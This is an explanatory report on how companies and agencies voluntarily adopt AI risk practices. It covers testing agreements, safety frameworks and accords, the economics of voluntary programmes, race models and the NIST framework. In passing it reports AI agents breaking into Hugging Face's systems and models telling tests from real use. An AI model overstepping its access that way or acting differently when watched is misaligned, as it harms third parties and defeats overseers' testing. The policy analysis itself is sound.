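# How Companies and Government Agencies Voluntarily Adopt AI Risk Practices

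## What counts as a voluntary AI risk practice

An AI risk practice is a repeatable step that an organisation takes to find, measure, reduce or report harm from an AI system. For example, companies test their models for dangerous abilities, limit who can use them, document how they were trained and report accidents. No general federal law in the United States requires these steps, though a few states and foreign governments have begun to require some of them. Organisations therefore adopt most of these practices by choice, through standards, pledges and agreements.

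Pre-deployment testing, in which people outside a company examine a model before its public release, is one example of a voluntary practice. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government staff evaluate unreleased models. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which gave testers a clearer view of what the model itself could do. OpenAI and Anthropic had held agreements since 2024 and renegotiated them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test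 AI models*, all five major American labs were now taking part.

No law required any of them to sign. Four weeks later President Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a scheme through which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The same section rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline, and they can still release their models.

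A practice counts as voluntary here if no law compelled it when the organisation adopted it, even if the organisation was under other pressure to do so. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* forecasts that participation may come close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. There was already some pressure in May, when, according to Tom's Hardware, the agreements came one day after reports that the administration was considering a compulsory review of new models.

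### The instruments

A standard is a document of common requirements or recommendations written by a body outside the firm. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework makes recommendations, while ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, sets requirements that an outsider can check. Certification is a statement by an outside body that an organisation meets a standard, so it is possible for ISO/IEC 42001 but not for the NIST framework, which has no requirements to pass or fail.

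Auditing is broader than certification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from over 30 countries, defines audits as formal reviews, by the organisation or an external party, of a model's performance and impacts or of an organisation's compliance with standards, policies and procedures. So an auditor can report that a company's controls work as the company described them without certifying anything, because the benchmark is the company's own description.

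A public commitment is a promise a company makes openly about its conduct, often to a government. The most prominent American example is the White House Accord, which six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Because several companies usually sign the same text, these commitments tend to be short and general.

A company framework is longer and belongs to a single firm. The type that matters most here is the frontier safety framework, which is built around what Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as meaningful help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests each new model and, if the model reaches the threshold, applies safeguards it specified in advance. In the version of OpenAI's framework that they describe, a "High" rating requires security controls and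 safeguards, and a "Critical" rating requires halting further development until the safeguards meet a set standard. The company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise the document.

A testing agreement gives named outsiders, such as government staff at CAISI or a private evaluator, access to a model. It usually specifies what they may examine and what they must keep secret. Under an information-sharing agreement, the parties warn each other about software flaws, misuse or accidents, but need not share the model. One agreement can cover both, and NIST describes CAISI's agreements as supporting information-sharing as well as testing.

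The word "framework" causes confusion because people use it for three different instruments. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a standard for organisations in general. A frontier safety framework is one company's policy. The "voluntary framework" in the June 2026 order is a scheme for testing agreements with the government. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the scheme's terms were still secret a month after officials finished it.

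### From private habit to rule with penalties

These instruments differ in how binding they are. The table arranges typical cases by the consequences an organisation faces if it drops the practice.

| Position | Example | What the organisation faces if it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private habit | A team tests every model for misuse and tells nobody outside | Nothing, since outsiders never learn of it |
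| Published policy | A frontier safety framework | Criticism, which it can blunt by revising the policy first |
| Promise to others | The White House Accord | Embarrassment and lost goodwill in government |
| Signed agreement | A testing agreement, or a sales contract that requires certification | Loss of the arrangement or the customer, and perhaps a claim for breach |
| Expected practice | A standard that courts, insurers or regulators treat as a sign of care | A weaker legal defence or dearer insurance |
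| Rule with penalties | Duties on model developers under the EU AI Act | Fines or restrictions on sale |

The scale measures how binding a practice is, not how good it is. A firm may run excellent tests out of internal habit, while another may meet a legal duty with only paperwork.

A practice can also move along the scale while its content stays much the same. Frontier safety frameworks have moved most of the way from voluntary to required. Several developers began publishing them on their own initiative in 2023. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 developers publicly committed to publish one. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated theirs in 2025. That same year California passed SB 53, a transparency law that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties for violations. The law still lets each developer choose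 its own thresholds, so how strict to make the framework remains optional.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. But the code exists to help companies comply with the AI Act, which binds developers whether or not they sign. A company that declines to sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

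Government requirements can also give way to voluntary arrangements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instructed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. When his administration took up pre-release access again in 2026, it made participation voluntary for companies and cut the planned review period from 90 days to 30 before issuing its order, according to Mondaq.

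### Developers and deployers

Two groups of organisations adopt these practices. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models. Deployers use AI systems, usually ones that others built, in their own work. For example, a hospital might use AI to summarise patient notes, or a benefits agency might use it to sort claims. Some companies, such as Google and Microsoft, are both developers and deployers.

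Bengio and colleagues found that most frontier safety frameworks concentrate on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on hacking, and on models acting autonomously. The frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual sexual images. Deployers worry about more ordinary failures, such as a wrong summary in a patient's file, a leak of confidential data or a decision that discriminates unlawfully.

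Deployers and developers also have different incentives. When a hospital's system makes mistakes, the hospital's own patients suffer and may sue, so the hospital recovers at least part of what it spends on precautions. If a model helps a stranger on another continent attack a water supply, most of the damage falls on people who never dealt with the developer. Precautions against that kind of harm benefit everyone, but the developer alone pays for them and may lose time to its rivals. Deployers, however, cannot see inside the models they use. They depend on the developer to disclose how a model was trained and where it fails, and Bengio and colleagues describe information sharing along the supply chain as limited.

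Frontier developers are few enough that a researcher can list them all and read every framework. There are many thousands of deployers, so anyone who wants to know how many follow a standard has to rely on surveys in which organisations describe their own behaviour. An "adoption" figure therefore means something different for each group.

### The public bodies

Seven public bodies recur in any account of these practices.

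- NIST researches and tests AI systems and writes guidelines and standards, as it explains in NIST's *Super intelligence*, and has no power to make private firms follow them.
- CAISI, inside NIST, is industry's main point of contact in the US government for model testing and helps companies to develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
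- The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, has a director who decides under the June 2026 order which models are capable enough at hacking to fall within the testing scheme.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks, and can issue orders to federal agencies about their own systems.
- The Treasury leads the effort, under the same order, to set up a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair.
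- The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government's science department, tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and is the only one of the seven whose main task includes enforcing AI law against developers.

The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026, its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

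On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the technologies in the existing statutory definition of AI, and agencies need not revise older regulations and contracts. An American document from late 2026 about "SI standards" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot, although elsewhere "superintelligence" still usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI".

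### Sign-up, conduct and risk

Evidence about voluntary practices bears on whether an organisation signed up, whether its conduct changed, and whether risk fell. Discussions often conflate these separate questions.

The White House Accord shows how much the answers can differ. Its signatures are public, so anyone can check which companies signed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The agreement created no new regulatory requirements.

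Changes in conduct are harder to establish because they require a comparison with what the companies would have done anyway. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) pointed out that the signatories were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised them before. A company could therefore comply fully with those steps without changing anything. By early November, the administration had also not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

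After signing the Accord, OpenAI arranged for four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work with its internal models and systems, and linked this to its commitments under the Accord. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also lists other plausible causes. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and California had just sued the company over its safety record. OpenAI had also worked with outside evaluators for years. The new access looks like a real change in conduct, but we can't tell from this sequence of events how much of it the Accord caused.

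Studies that cover many organisations tend to have better data on sign-up than on anything else. Bengio and colleagues cite research on earlier voluntary commitments that found fulfilment varied by measure, and they list how far companies keep their commitments as a gap in the evidence. The pattern is similar for governments. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led an assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body. Most had the institutions in place but did worse on verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so even a high score would not show that anyone used the arrangements.

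Whether risk fell is the hardest of the three questions to answer. The gravest harms are rare or have not yet happened, so a year without them after a pledge is little evidence that the pledge reduced risk. A company that does everything it promised may also learn less than it hopes, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and testers can miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that risk is not necessarily low when testers find no problem. Part of the danger also comes from developers that signed nothing, whose models are not covered by the signatories' precautions.

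## Why firms adopt practices that no law requires

Some frontier developers pay for precautions that mostly protect people outside the company. Most of the research on why firms adopt voluntary practices comes from pollution control, where researchers can check a company's emissions after it joins a voluntary program. That research offers several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same firm.

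### Savings, threats and reputation

The simplest explanation is that a practice pays for itself. American utilities run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their reactors and passes on what it learns. An INPO executive whom Camacho (2026) interviewed for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility has commercial reasons to prevent one. But a firm can make savings like these without joining a voluntary programme. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash therefore credit such a programme only with what it adds to what firms would do for their own profit.

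Firms may also adopt practices voluntarily to head off regulation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements between regulators and polluters in which the threat of legislation gives firms a reason to agree. If there is a 50% chance of a law that would cost a firm 60, the firm should accept any agreement that removes the threat and costs less than 30. If the chance is only 10%, the firm should pay no more than 6, so a weaker threat leads to a weaker agreement.

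Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, offered a less flattering account, in which governments turn to voluntary programmes because political opposition has already made environmental taxes infeasible. Such a programme is a sign that no serious threat exists. American AI policy in 2026 partly fits both accounts. Reports of a possible compulsory review preceded the May testing agreements, which fits Segerson and Miceli's account, but the June executive order then ruled out mandatory licensing, which looks more like Lyon's.

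A third motive is to protect a reputation that a whole industry shares. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Industry polls also showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputation of careful ones. Nash observed in a National Academies chapter that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

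Companies also want to signal their quality to buyers who cannot inspect them. A certificate helps if a careless firm would find it harder to get than a careful one. In its early years, ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cost a facility between $25,000 and more than $100,000 to set up and have audited. Ford required its suppliers to be certified, and insurers and government purchasers can make similar demands. But the signal fails if any firm can easily get the certificate. King and Lenox describe how membership in a voluntary program can then become a smoke screen, because it makes good and bad performers look alike.

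Potoski and Prakash combine several of these motives in a theory of "green clubs". They borrow the economist James Buchanan's idea of a club good, which many people can enjoy at once but which its owners can deny to outsiders. The reputation of ISO 14001 is a club good because only certified firms can use it, whereas any chemical company benefits when the industry's image improves, even if it spends nothing on safety. A club's exclusive reputation gives a firm a reason to join even if it would never have taken the same steps alone. The benefit shrinks as more firms join, though, and once all of them have, membership no longer distinguishes a firm from its competitors.

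### An illustrative example with six firms

This example uses invented numbers to show how these motives interact. Six firms can each adopt a safety practice that costs the firm 10 and brings it a private benefit of 4, so a firm that adopts it loses 6, ignoring any effect on regulation. Legislators are considering a regulation that would cost each firm 60. Each firm that adopts the practice lowers the chance of the regulation by 5 percentage points, so adoption by all six lowers it by 30 points.

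Each firm that adopts saves every firm 5% of 60, or 3, in expected regulatory cost. If all six adopt, each saves 18, loses 6 on the practice, and ends up 12 better off than if none had adopted. If one firm then drops out while the other five continue, it still saves 15 and no longer loses the 6, so it is 3 better off than if it had stayed.

The same calculation applies to every firm, however many others adopt. Without a further incentive, no firm adopts, and all six miss out on the 12. This is the free-rider problem, in which each firm can benefit from others' precautions without paying for its own. The agreement holds only if leaving costs a firm more than 3. A fine of 4 would work, as would a members-only benefit worth 4, such as a certificate that wins contracts.

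The table varies the size of the threat and the number of firms. In every row, adoption by the whole industry lowers the chance of regulation by 30 percentage points, and each firm contributes an equal share of that reduction.

| Cost of regulation to each firm | Number of firms | Gain to each firm if all adopt | Gain from dropping out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 30 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
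| 100 | 6 | 24 | 1 |
| 140 | 6 | 36 | −1 |
| 60 | 2 | 12 | −3 |
| 60 | 12 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 100 | 12 | 5.8 |

Firms have less reason to free-ride when the threatened regulation would cost them more. If the regulation would cost each firm more than 120, each adopts even without a penalty for refusing, because cutting the chance of regulation by 5 percentage points is worth more than the 6 it spends. If the regulation would cost each firm less than 20, even joint adoption costs more than it saves. Between 20 and 120, every firm wants the agreement to exist but would rather not join it.

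Cooperation is harder with more firms. The joint gain stays at 12, but each firm's own contribution becomes negligible and the temptation to leave approaches the full 6. Frontier developers are few, so each can reasonably expect its own behaviour to affect what legislators do. A hospital that uses AI cannot expect this, so it will adopt a practice only for the private benefit or for benefits reserved for members. Cooperation is also easier when firms differ in size. King and Lenox suggest that a company like DuPont bears so much of the chemical industry's collective reputation that it gains from joining regardless of what the others do.

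The example assumes that each adopter counts equally, and the result changes if it is the total that matters. Suppose legislators drop the regulation only if all six firms adopt. A firm that leaves then loses 18 and saves 6, so nobody leaves. (Nobody has a reason to go first either, so the firms could get stuck with no adoption at all.)

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that, under an industry-wide threat, a critical number of firms may act even while others free-ride. In the six-firm example, with three adopters, each adopter gains 3 and each outsider gains 9. With only two adopters, each breaks even. So if one of the three left, the other two would have no reason to continue, and the firm that left would gain 0 instead of 3.

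Voluntary adoption also may not make regulation less likely, because a practice that several companies already follow is easier to write into law. Legislators can point out that it works and that the companies can afford it. California wrote frontier safety frameworks into law after several developers had adopted them. A developer that foresaw this might have found the threat of regulation a poor reason to adopt one voluntarily.

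### Programmes without penalties

Any test of these ideas has to deal with self-selection. Firms choose whether to join a programme, so members differ from non-members before it starts. Whatever the programme does, members will look good if mostly clean firms join and bad if dirty firms join for protection. Researchers have corrected for this in different ways, and their results depend a good deal on the correction.

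In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 Program, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed, and they received certificates and good publicity. EPA set no penalty for refusing or dropping out. It also described participation as "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008), meaning that members would get no easier treatment from inspectors. By EPA's own count, releases reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. But because the baseline was 1988, some of that fall happened before any company had joined.

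Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, asked whether plants that signed up cut pollution more than comparable plants that did not. They studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies. Only 126 of the plants had made their own commitment. Between 1991 and 1995, those 126 plants cut their releases of the target chemicals by 46.3%, compared with 42.8% for the rest.

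To correct for self-selection, Vidovic and Khanna used characteristics such as size and past emissions to estimate how likely each company was to join, and then how likely each of its plants was to do so. They used each plant's predicted likelihood in place of its actual choice, which removes much of the influence of hidden differences between volunteers and non-volunteers. They also controlled for each plant's emissions in the previous year. Joining made no statistically significant difference in two of their three main models, but in the third, participating plants cut emissions significantly more. A larger sample of 8,583 plants again showed no significant effect.

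They favour the explanation that the plants would have cut their releases anyway. A federal law had recently forced plants to publish their toxic emissions, and that publicity may have caused the cuts credited to the programme. This is plausible, but they compared only plants whose companies had joined the programme. If a company responded by cutting releases at every plant, whether or not the plant had signed anything, the comparison would not detect this effect.

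Khanna and Damon (1999) compared participating companies with others and found that participants made larger reductions, though these fell short of the programme's overall goals. EPA (2016) described the evidence on national voluntary programmes as mixed. Its working paper also describes a problem with all such comparisons. Members and non-members both face the threat of regulation, so both may cut their emissions, in which case a study that only compares the two groups will find little difference.

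The chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in response to Bhopal, and the industry's main trade association made participation a condition of membership from 1989. The programme's ten principles and six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which specified the functions companies should perform but set no emissions levels. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

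King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. Bigger and better-known firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, as the reputation argument implies. Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join.

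Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members cut theirs at about the same pace after 1990 as before, while the rest of the industry sped up. To deal with self-selection, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between firms. The estimated effect of membership then depends only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, and it was no longer significant. There is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down. The faster progress of non-members might even count as a success, if the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

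Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried a different correction, based on a company's other plants, for 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. If local pressure in New Jersey gives Dow Chemical a reason to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to conditions there. With this method, they found that membership brought no reduction in pollution relative to plant size. In several versions, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to similar plants, which would cancel more than a year of the average decline. The method works only if companies don't pass cleaner technology from one plant to another, since if they did, conditions in New Jersey would directly affect pollution in Louisiana.

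Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes free-riding from two other problems that could explain why members do worse. Under adverse selection, the firms with the most to hide join because membership helps conceal their performance. Under moral hazard, firms relax once they have joined because nobody checks on them. Responsible Care was vulnerable to both problems until 2002, when the association began to require outside certification. King argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes check compliance impartially, often through third parties, and discipline members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation.

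The law required chemical plants to report their releases in pounds, whether or not they had joined a programme, and these studies depended on that data. AI developers publish no comparable figure for the risk from a model, so an AI programme as weak as Responsible Care could run for years without anyone being able to show that it was weak. On the other hand, the chemical association had about 180 members, many of them obscure. Journalists and rivals constantly scrutinise the handful of leading AI developers, so it is harder for OpenAI to escape notice than it was for a small solvent maker.

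### Programmes with someone checking

ISO 14001 requires a facility to review its environmental practices, write a plan and assign responsibility for it. Facilities may declare their own compliance, but the standards body strongly encourages outside audits, and certified facilities must be audited again every year. The standard does not require a facility to pollute less, or even to prove that it obeys the law.

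Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. In 2000 and 2001, certified facilities were out of compliance with air pollution rules 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After correcting for self-selection, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

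Potoski and Prakash's correction works in two stages. The first predicts which facilities join. Facilities with a middling compliance record were the most likely to join, and those that always or never complied were the least likely. Frequent government inspections also made joining more likely. The second stage compares compliance records, adjusting for the hidden traits that the first stage suggests. To separate the two stages, Potoski and Prakash assumed that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by affecting whether it joins, reasoning that clean air rules mostly govern equipment and paperwork rather than the quantity emitted.

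That assumption is debatable, since a heavy polluter probably has more equipment that can go wrong. Most of the 25 days comes from the correction rather than the raw gap. Prakash and Potoski got the same result from several other statistical models, and they controlled for each facility's record in 1995 and 1996. It is reasonable to believe that certification helped, but how much it helped is far less certain. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that members also pollute less on average.

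The two researchers explain the result partly by the auditors, who make it harder for a firm to join and then do nothing. They warn against treating it as a case for replacing regulation, because they do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the mandatory rules were weaker. The result is hard to apply to AI mainly because the benefit they measured was better compliance with a detailed law, and there is no general federal AI law to comply with. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, has a similar design, and a hospital could use it to comply with existing privacy and discrimination law, much as a factory used ISO 14001. But for the dangers that frontier developers test for, an auditor would mostly be checking the developer's paperwork against goals the developer chose.

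INPO goes further than any of these programmes. Utilities created it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor because they believed another accident anywhere could ruin them all. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs. INPO monitors operating data continuously and makes periodic site visits. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything the commission does.

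INPO also has regulatory power behind it. According to King and Lenox, it has twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The two bodies also prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) together. The blogger aashishreddy points out that under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, every reactor operator owes extra premiums after a major accident at anyone's plant. Each utility therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected.

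Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC was regulating the utilities over the same years. Every utility joined INPO, which rules out self-selection but leaves no non-members to compare with.

By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined the supplier programme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). An adviser to Aalo Atomics, which had not joined, said it was too early to commit before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had settled how it would oversee small reactors. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers, who have not seen the benefits in reliability, tend to regard INPO as more red tape. Oklo, another of the nine, hopes to join.

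People have often wanted to copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a co-chair of the White House commission suggested a similar body for offshore drilling, to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry bodies could make good use of AI firms' expertise and resources.

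But most of the conditions that King and Lenox credit for INPO's success are missing in AI, and only the small number of firms clearly carries over. Government regulation had reduced competition between utilities, so they lost little by showing each other their problems. AI developers are racing each other and guard their methods. CAISI, the government's testing unit, cannot hold back a model the way the NRC can close a reactor. No law makes one developer pay for another's accident. Reactors change slowly enough for inspectors to gain decades of experience with them, but a developer may replace its leading model within months.

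### Models of a race

The pollution studies leave out the competition between developers, who may lose the market if they stop to test. The Anh Han and colleagues have studied this competition with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when players copy whoever is doing best. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) starts with a race between two developers. The winner takes a large prize, and developers who tie share it. In each round a developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster by a factor *s*. Skipping them also brings a risk *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has gained.

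The prize dominates the other payoffs, so the main result follows from comparing the developers' shares of it per round:

- If both are safe, each expects half the prize at normal speed, which we can write as 1/2.
- If both take risks, they get there *s* times faster but may lose everything, so each expects (1 − *p*) × *s*/2.
- If only one takes risks, it wins the whole prize and expects (1 − *p*) × *s*, while the safe developer gets almost nothing.

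The pair is better off safe whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But copying the more successful player leads to safety only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a lone risk-taker does so well. With *s* = 1.5, the value that Han and colleagues use, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, in the model, risk-taking is best for everyone. Between the thresholds, both developers would be better off safe but end up taking risks. Above 78%, they become careful without help.

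A regulator could punish all risk-taking. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), an earlier paper from the group, explored sanctions and rewards of this kind. But punishment also suppresses risk-taking where the danger is low and the risk-taking counts as useful innovation in the model. The group's overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), calls this problem over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only in the middle zone, but would need to know how dangerous a new technology is before anyone has used it.

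Han and colleagues instead let each developer decide, before the race, whether to offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment, but one that commits and then breaks the commitment is slowed down, either by the other developer, which also sets itself back somewhat, or by an outside institution.

In their simulations, this gives good results in all three zones. Where danger is low, developers who openly take risks prevail. In the lower part of the middle zone, the winning strategy is to commit, keep the promise, punish those who break theirs, and take risks against anyone who refuses to commit. A developer that refuses can then no longer free-ride by overtaking a careful rival. Where danger is higher, developers act safely even without committing.

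The result depends on the sanction. In the strong case, a cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, below an honest developer's speed of 1. If the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, some developers sign, cheat and survive. With institutional punishment, halving the penalty slows a cheat only to the honest developer's speed, and commitments then do less to prevent risk-taking in the middle zone. Only the decision to sign these "voluntary" commitments is voluntary, so the paper supports contracts with penalties and lends little support to pledges that a company can break without penalty.

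Several of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. A disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If a real AI system helps someone attack a hospital, the victims are outsiders, and counting their losses would shrink the range of conditions under which taking risks comes out as the better choice. Developers in the model can also see when a partner has cheated, while a real developer can skip a test without its rivals finding out. The model has only two players, although Han and colleagues say that versions with more players give qualitatively the same result. Its numbers were chosen to show how the mechanism works and don't come from data on any real race.

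It is also unclear who would punish violators. One AI company has no lawful way to slow another down, and antitrust law often limits what an industry body can impose on its members. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts or damaging a violator's public reputation. But a contract works only if someone can detect a breach and is entitled to enforce the terms.

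## How general standards are written and how many companies use them

An outsider can hold a company to a standard only if it is specific enough for compliance to be checked. Of the two general AI standards that companies cite most often, ISO/IEC 42001 is specific enough and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is not. Much of the difference comes from who wrote each one and for what purpose.

### How NIST wrote its framework

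In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress told NIST to work with the private and public sectors on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST published its first request for information on 29 July 2021 in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's daily journal of official notices. It asked companies, researchers, civil society groups and governments how they handled AI risks and where they struggled, gave them three weeks to answer, and said it would make relevant comments public.

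The notice also listed eight attributes that NIST wanted the framework to have, which settled much of the design before anyone had commented. The framework had to suit organisations of any size in any sector, work under any country's laws, and be "risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, and non-prescriptive". A text that must serve both a bank and a school district, under any legal system, can't be very specific about how accurate a particular system has to be. NIST also defined "responding" to a risk broadly, to include avoiding, reducing, sharing, transferring or accepting it.

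Drafting took another year and a half. According to Mondaq's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), NIST held its first workshop in October 2021, released a concept paper in December and published a first draft on 17 March 2022, with comments open until 29 April. For the workshop, NIST invited people from government, industry and academia who understood AI, and circulated a draft taxonomy of AI risks a few days beforehand (NIST, 2021). It released a second draft in August 2022 and the final version on 26 January 2023.

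NIST staff read the comments and decided what to change without a vote, though NIST calls the process "consensus-driven". NIST says it considered all suggestions and also approached consumer and civil society groups directly. This shows that the process was open, but not whose suggestions ended up in the text.

### A hiring screener under the four functions

The final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), groups its 72 recommended outcomes under four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a retailer buys software that reads applications for warehouse jobs and recommends which applicants to interview. (The retailer and its numbers are invented.)

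Govern covers the company's rules and responsibilities, and applies throughout the system's life. The retailer adds the screener to a list of the AI systems it uses, makes a manager responsible for it, and trains the recruiters who will see its recommendations. Because another company built the software, the retailer also negotiates the right to test it and the vendor's promise to report changes to the model.

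Map covers what the system is for and whom it could harm. The screener is meant for warehouse applications, so a store manager who uses it to decide promotions has gone beyond the use the retailer examined. Applicants bear most of the potential harm, although they had no say in the purchase. Someone who has a gap in their work history or writes in a second language might score badly for reasons unrelated to the job. The retailer should also record how well its recruiters did without the software, since people who skim a thousand applications make mistakes too.

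Measure means testing for the problems found during mapping. The retailer runs the screener on 1,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. The screener recommends 150 of the men (30%) and 105 of the women (21%), so women are selected at 0.7 times the men's rate. A long-standing rule of thumb in American employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The retailer also checks whether the same application gets the same result twice, and whether the people the screener recommends turn out to be good at the job. This last check is only partial, because the retailer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. The framework recommends documenting risks that a company cannot measure.

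In Manage, the company decides what to do. The retailer finds that the screener marks down applicants with career gaps, and the vendor removes that feature. The screener now recommends 130 women, which raises the ratio to 0.87. The retailer goes ahead with the screener, but has a recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications, gives applicants a way to complain, and makes sure it can switch the system off. It repeats the tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

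A second retailer could go through the same steps, find the same ratio of 0.7, and accept the risk because the software saves enough money. It might well be breaking discrimination law, but it would have followed the framework about as faithfully as the first retailer, because NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. So when a company says it uses the NIST framework, we learn roughly which questions it considered but very little about what it decided.

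### Profiles and revisions

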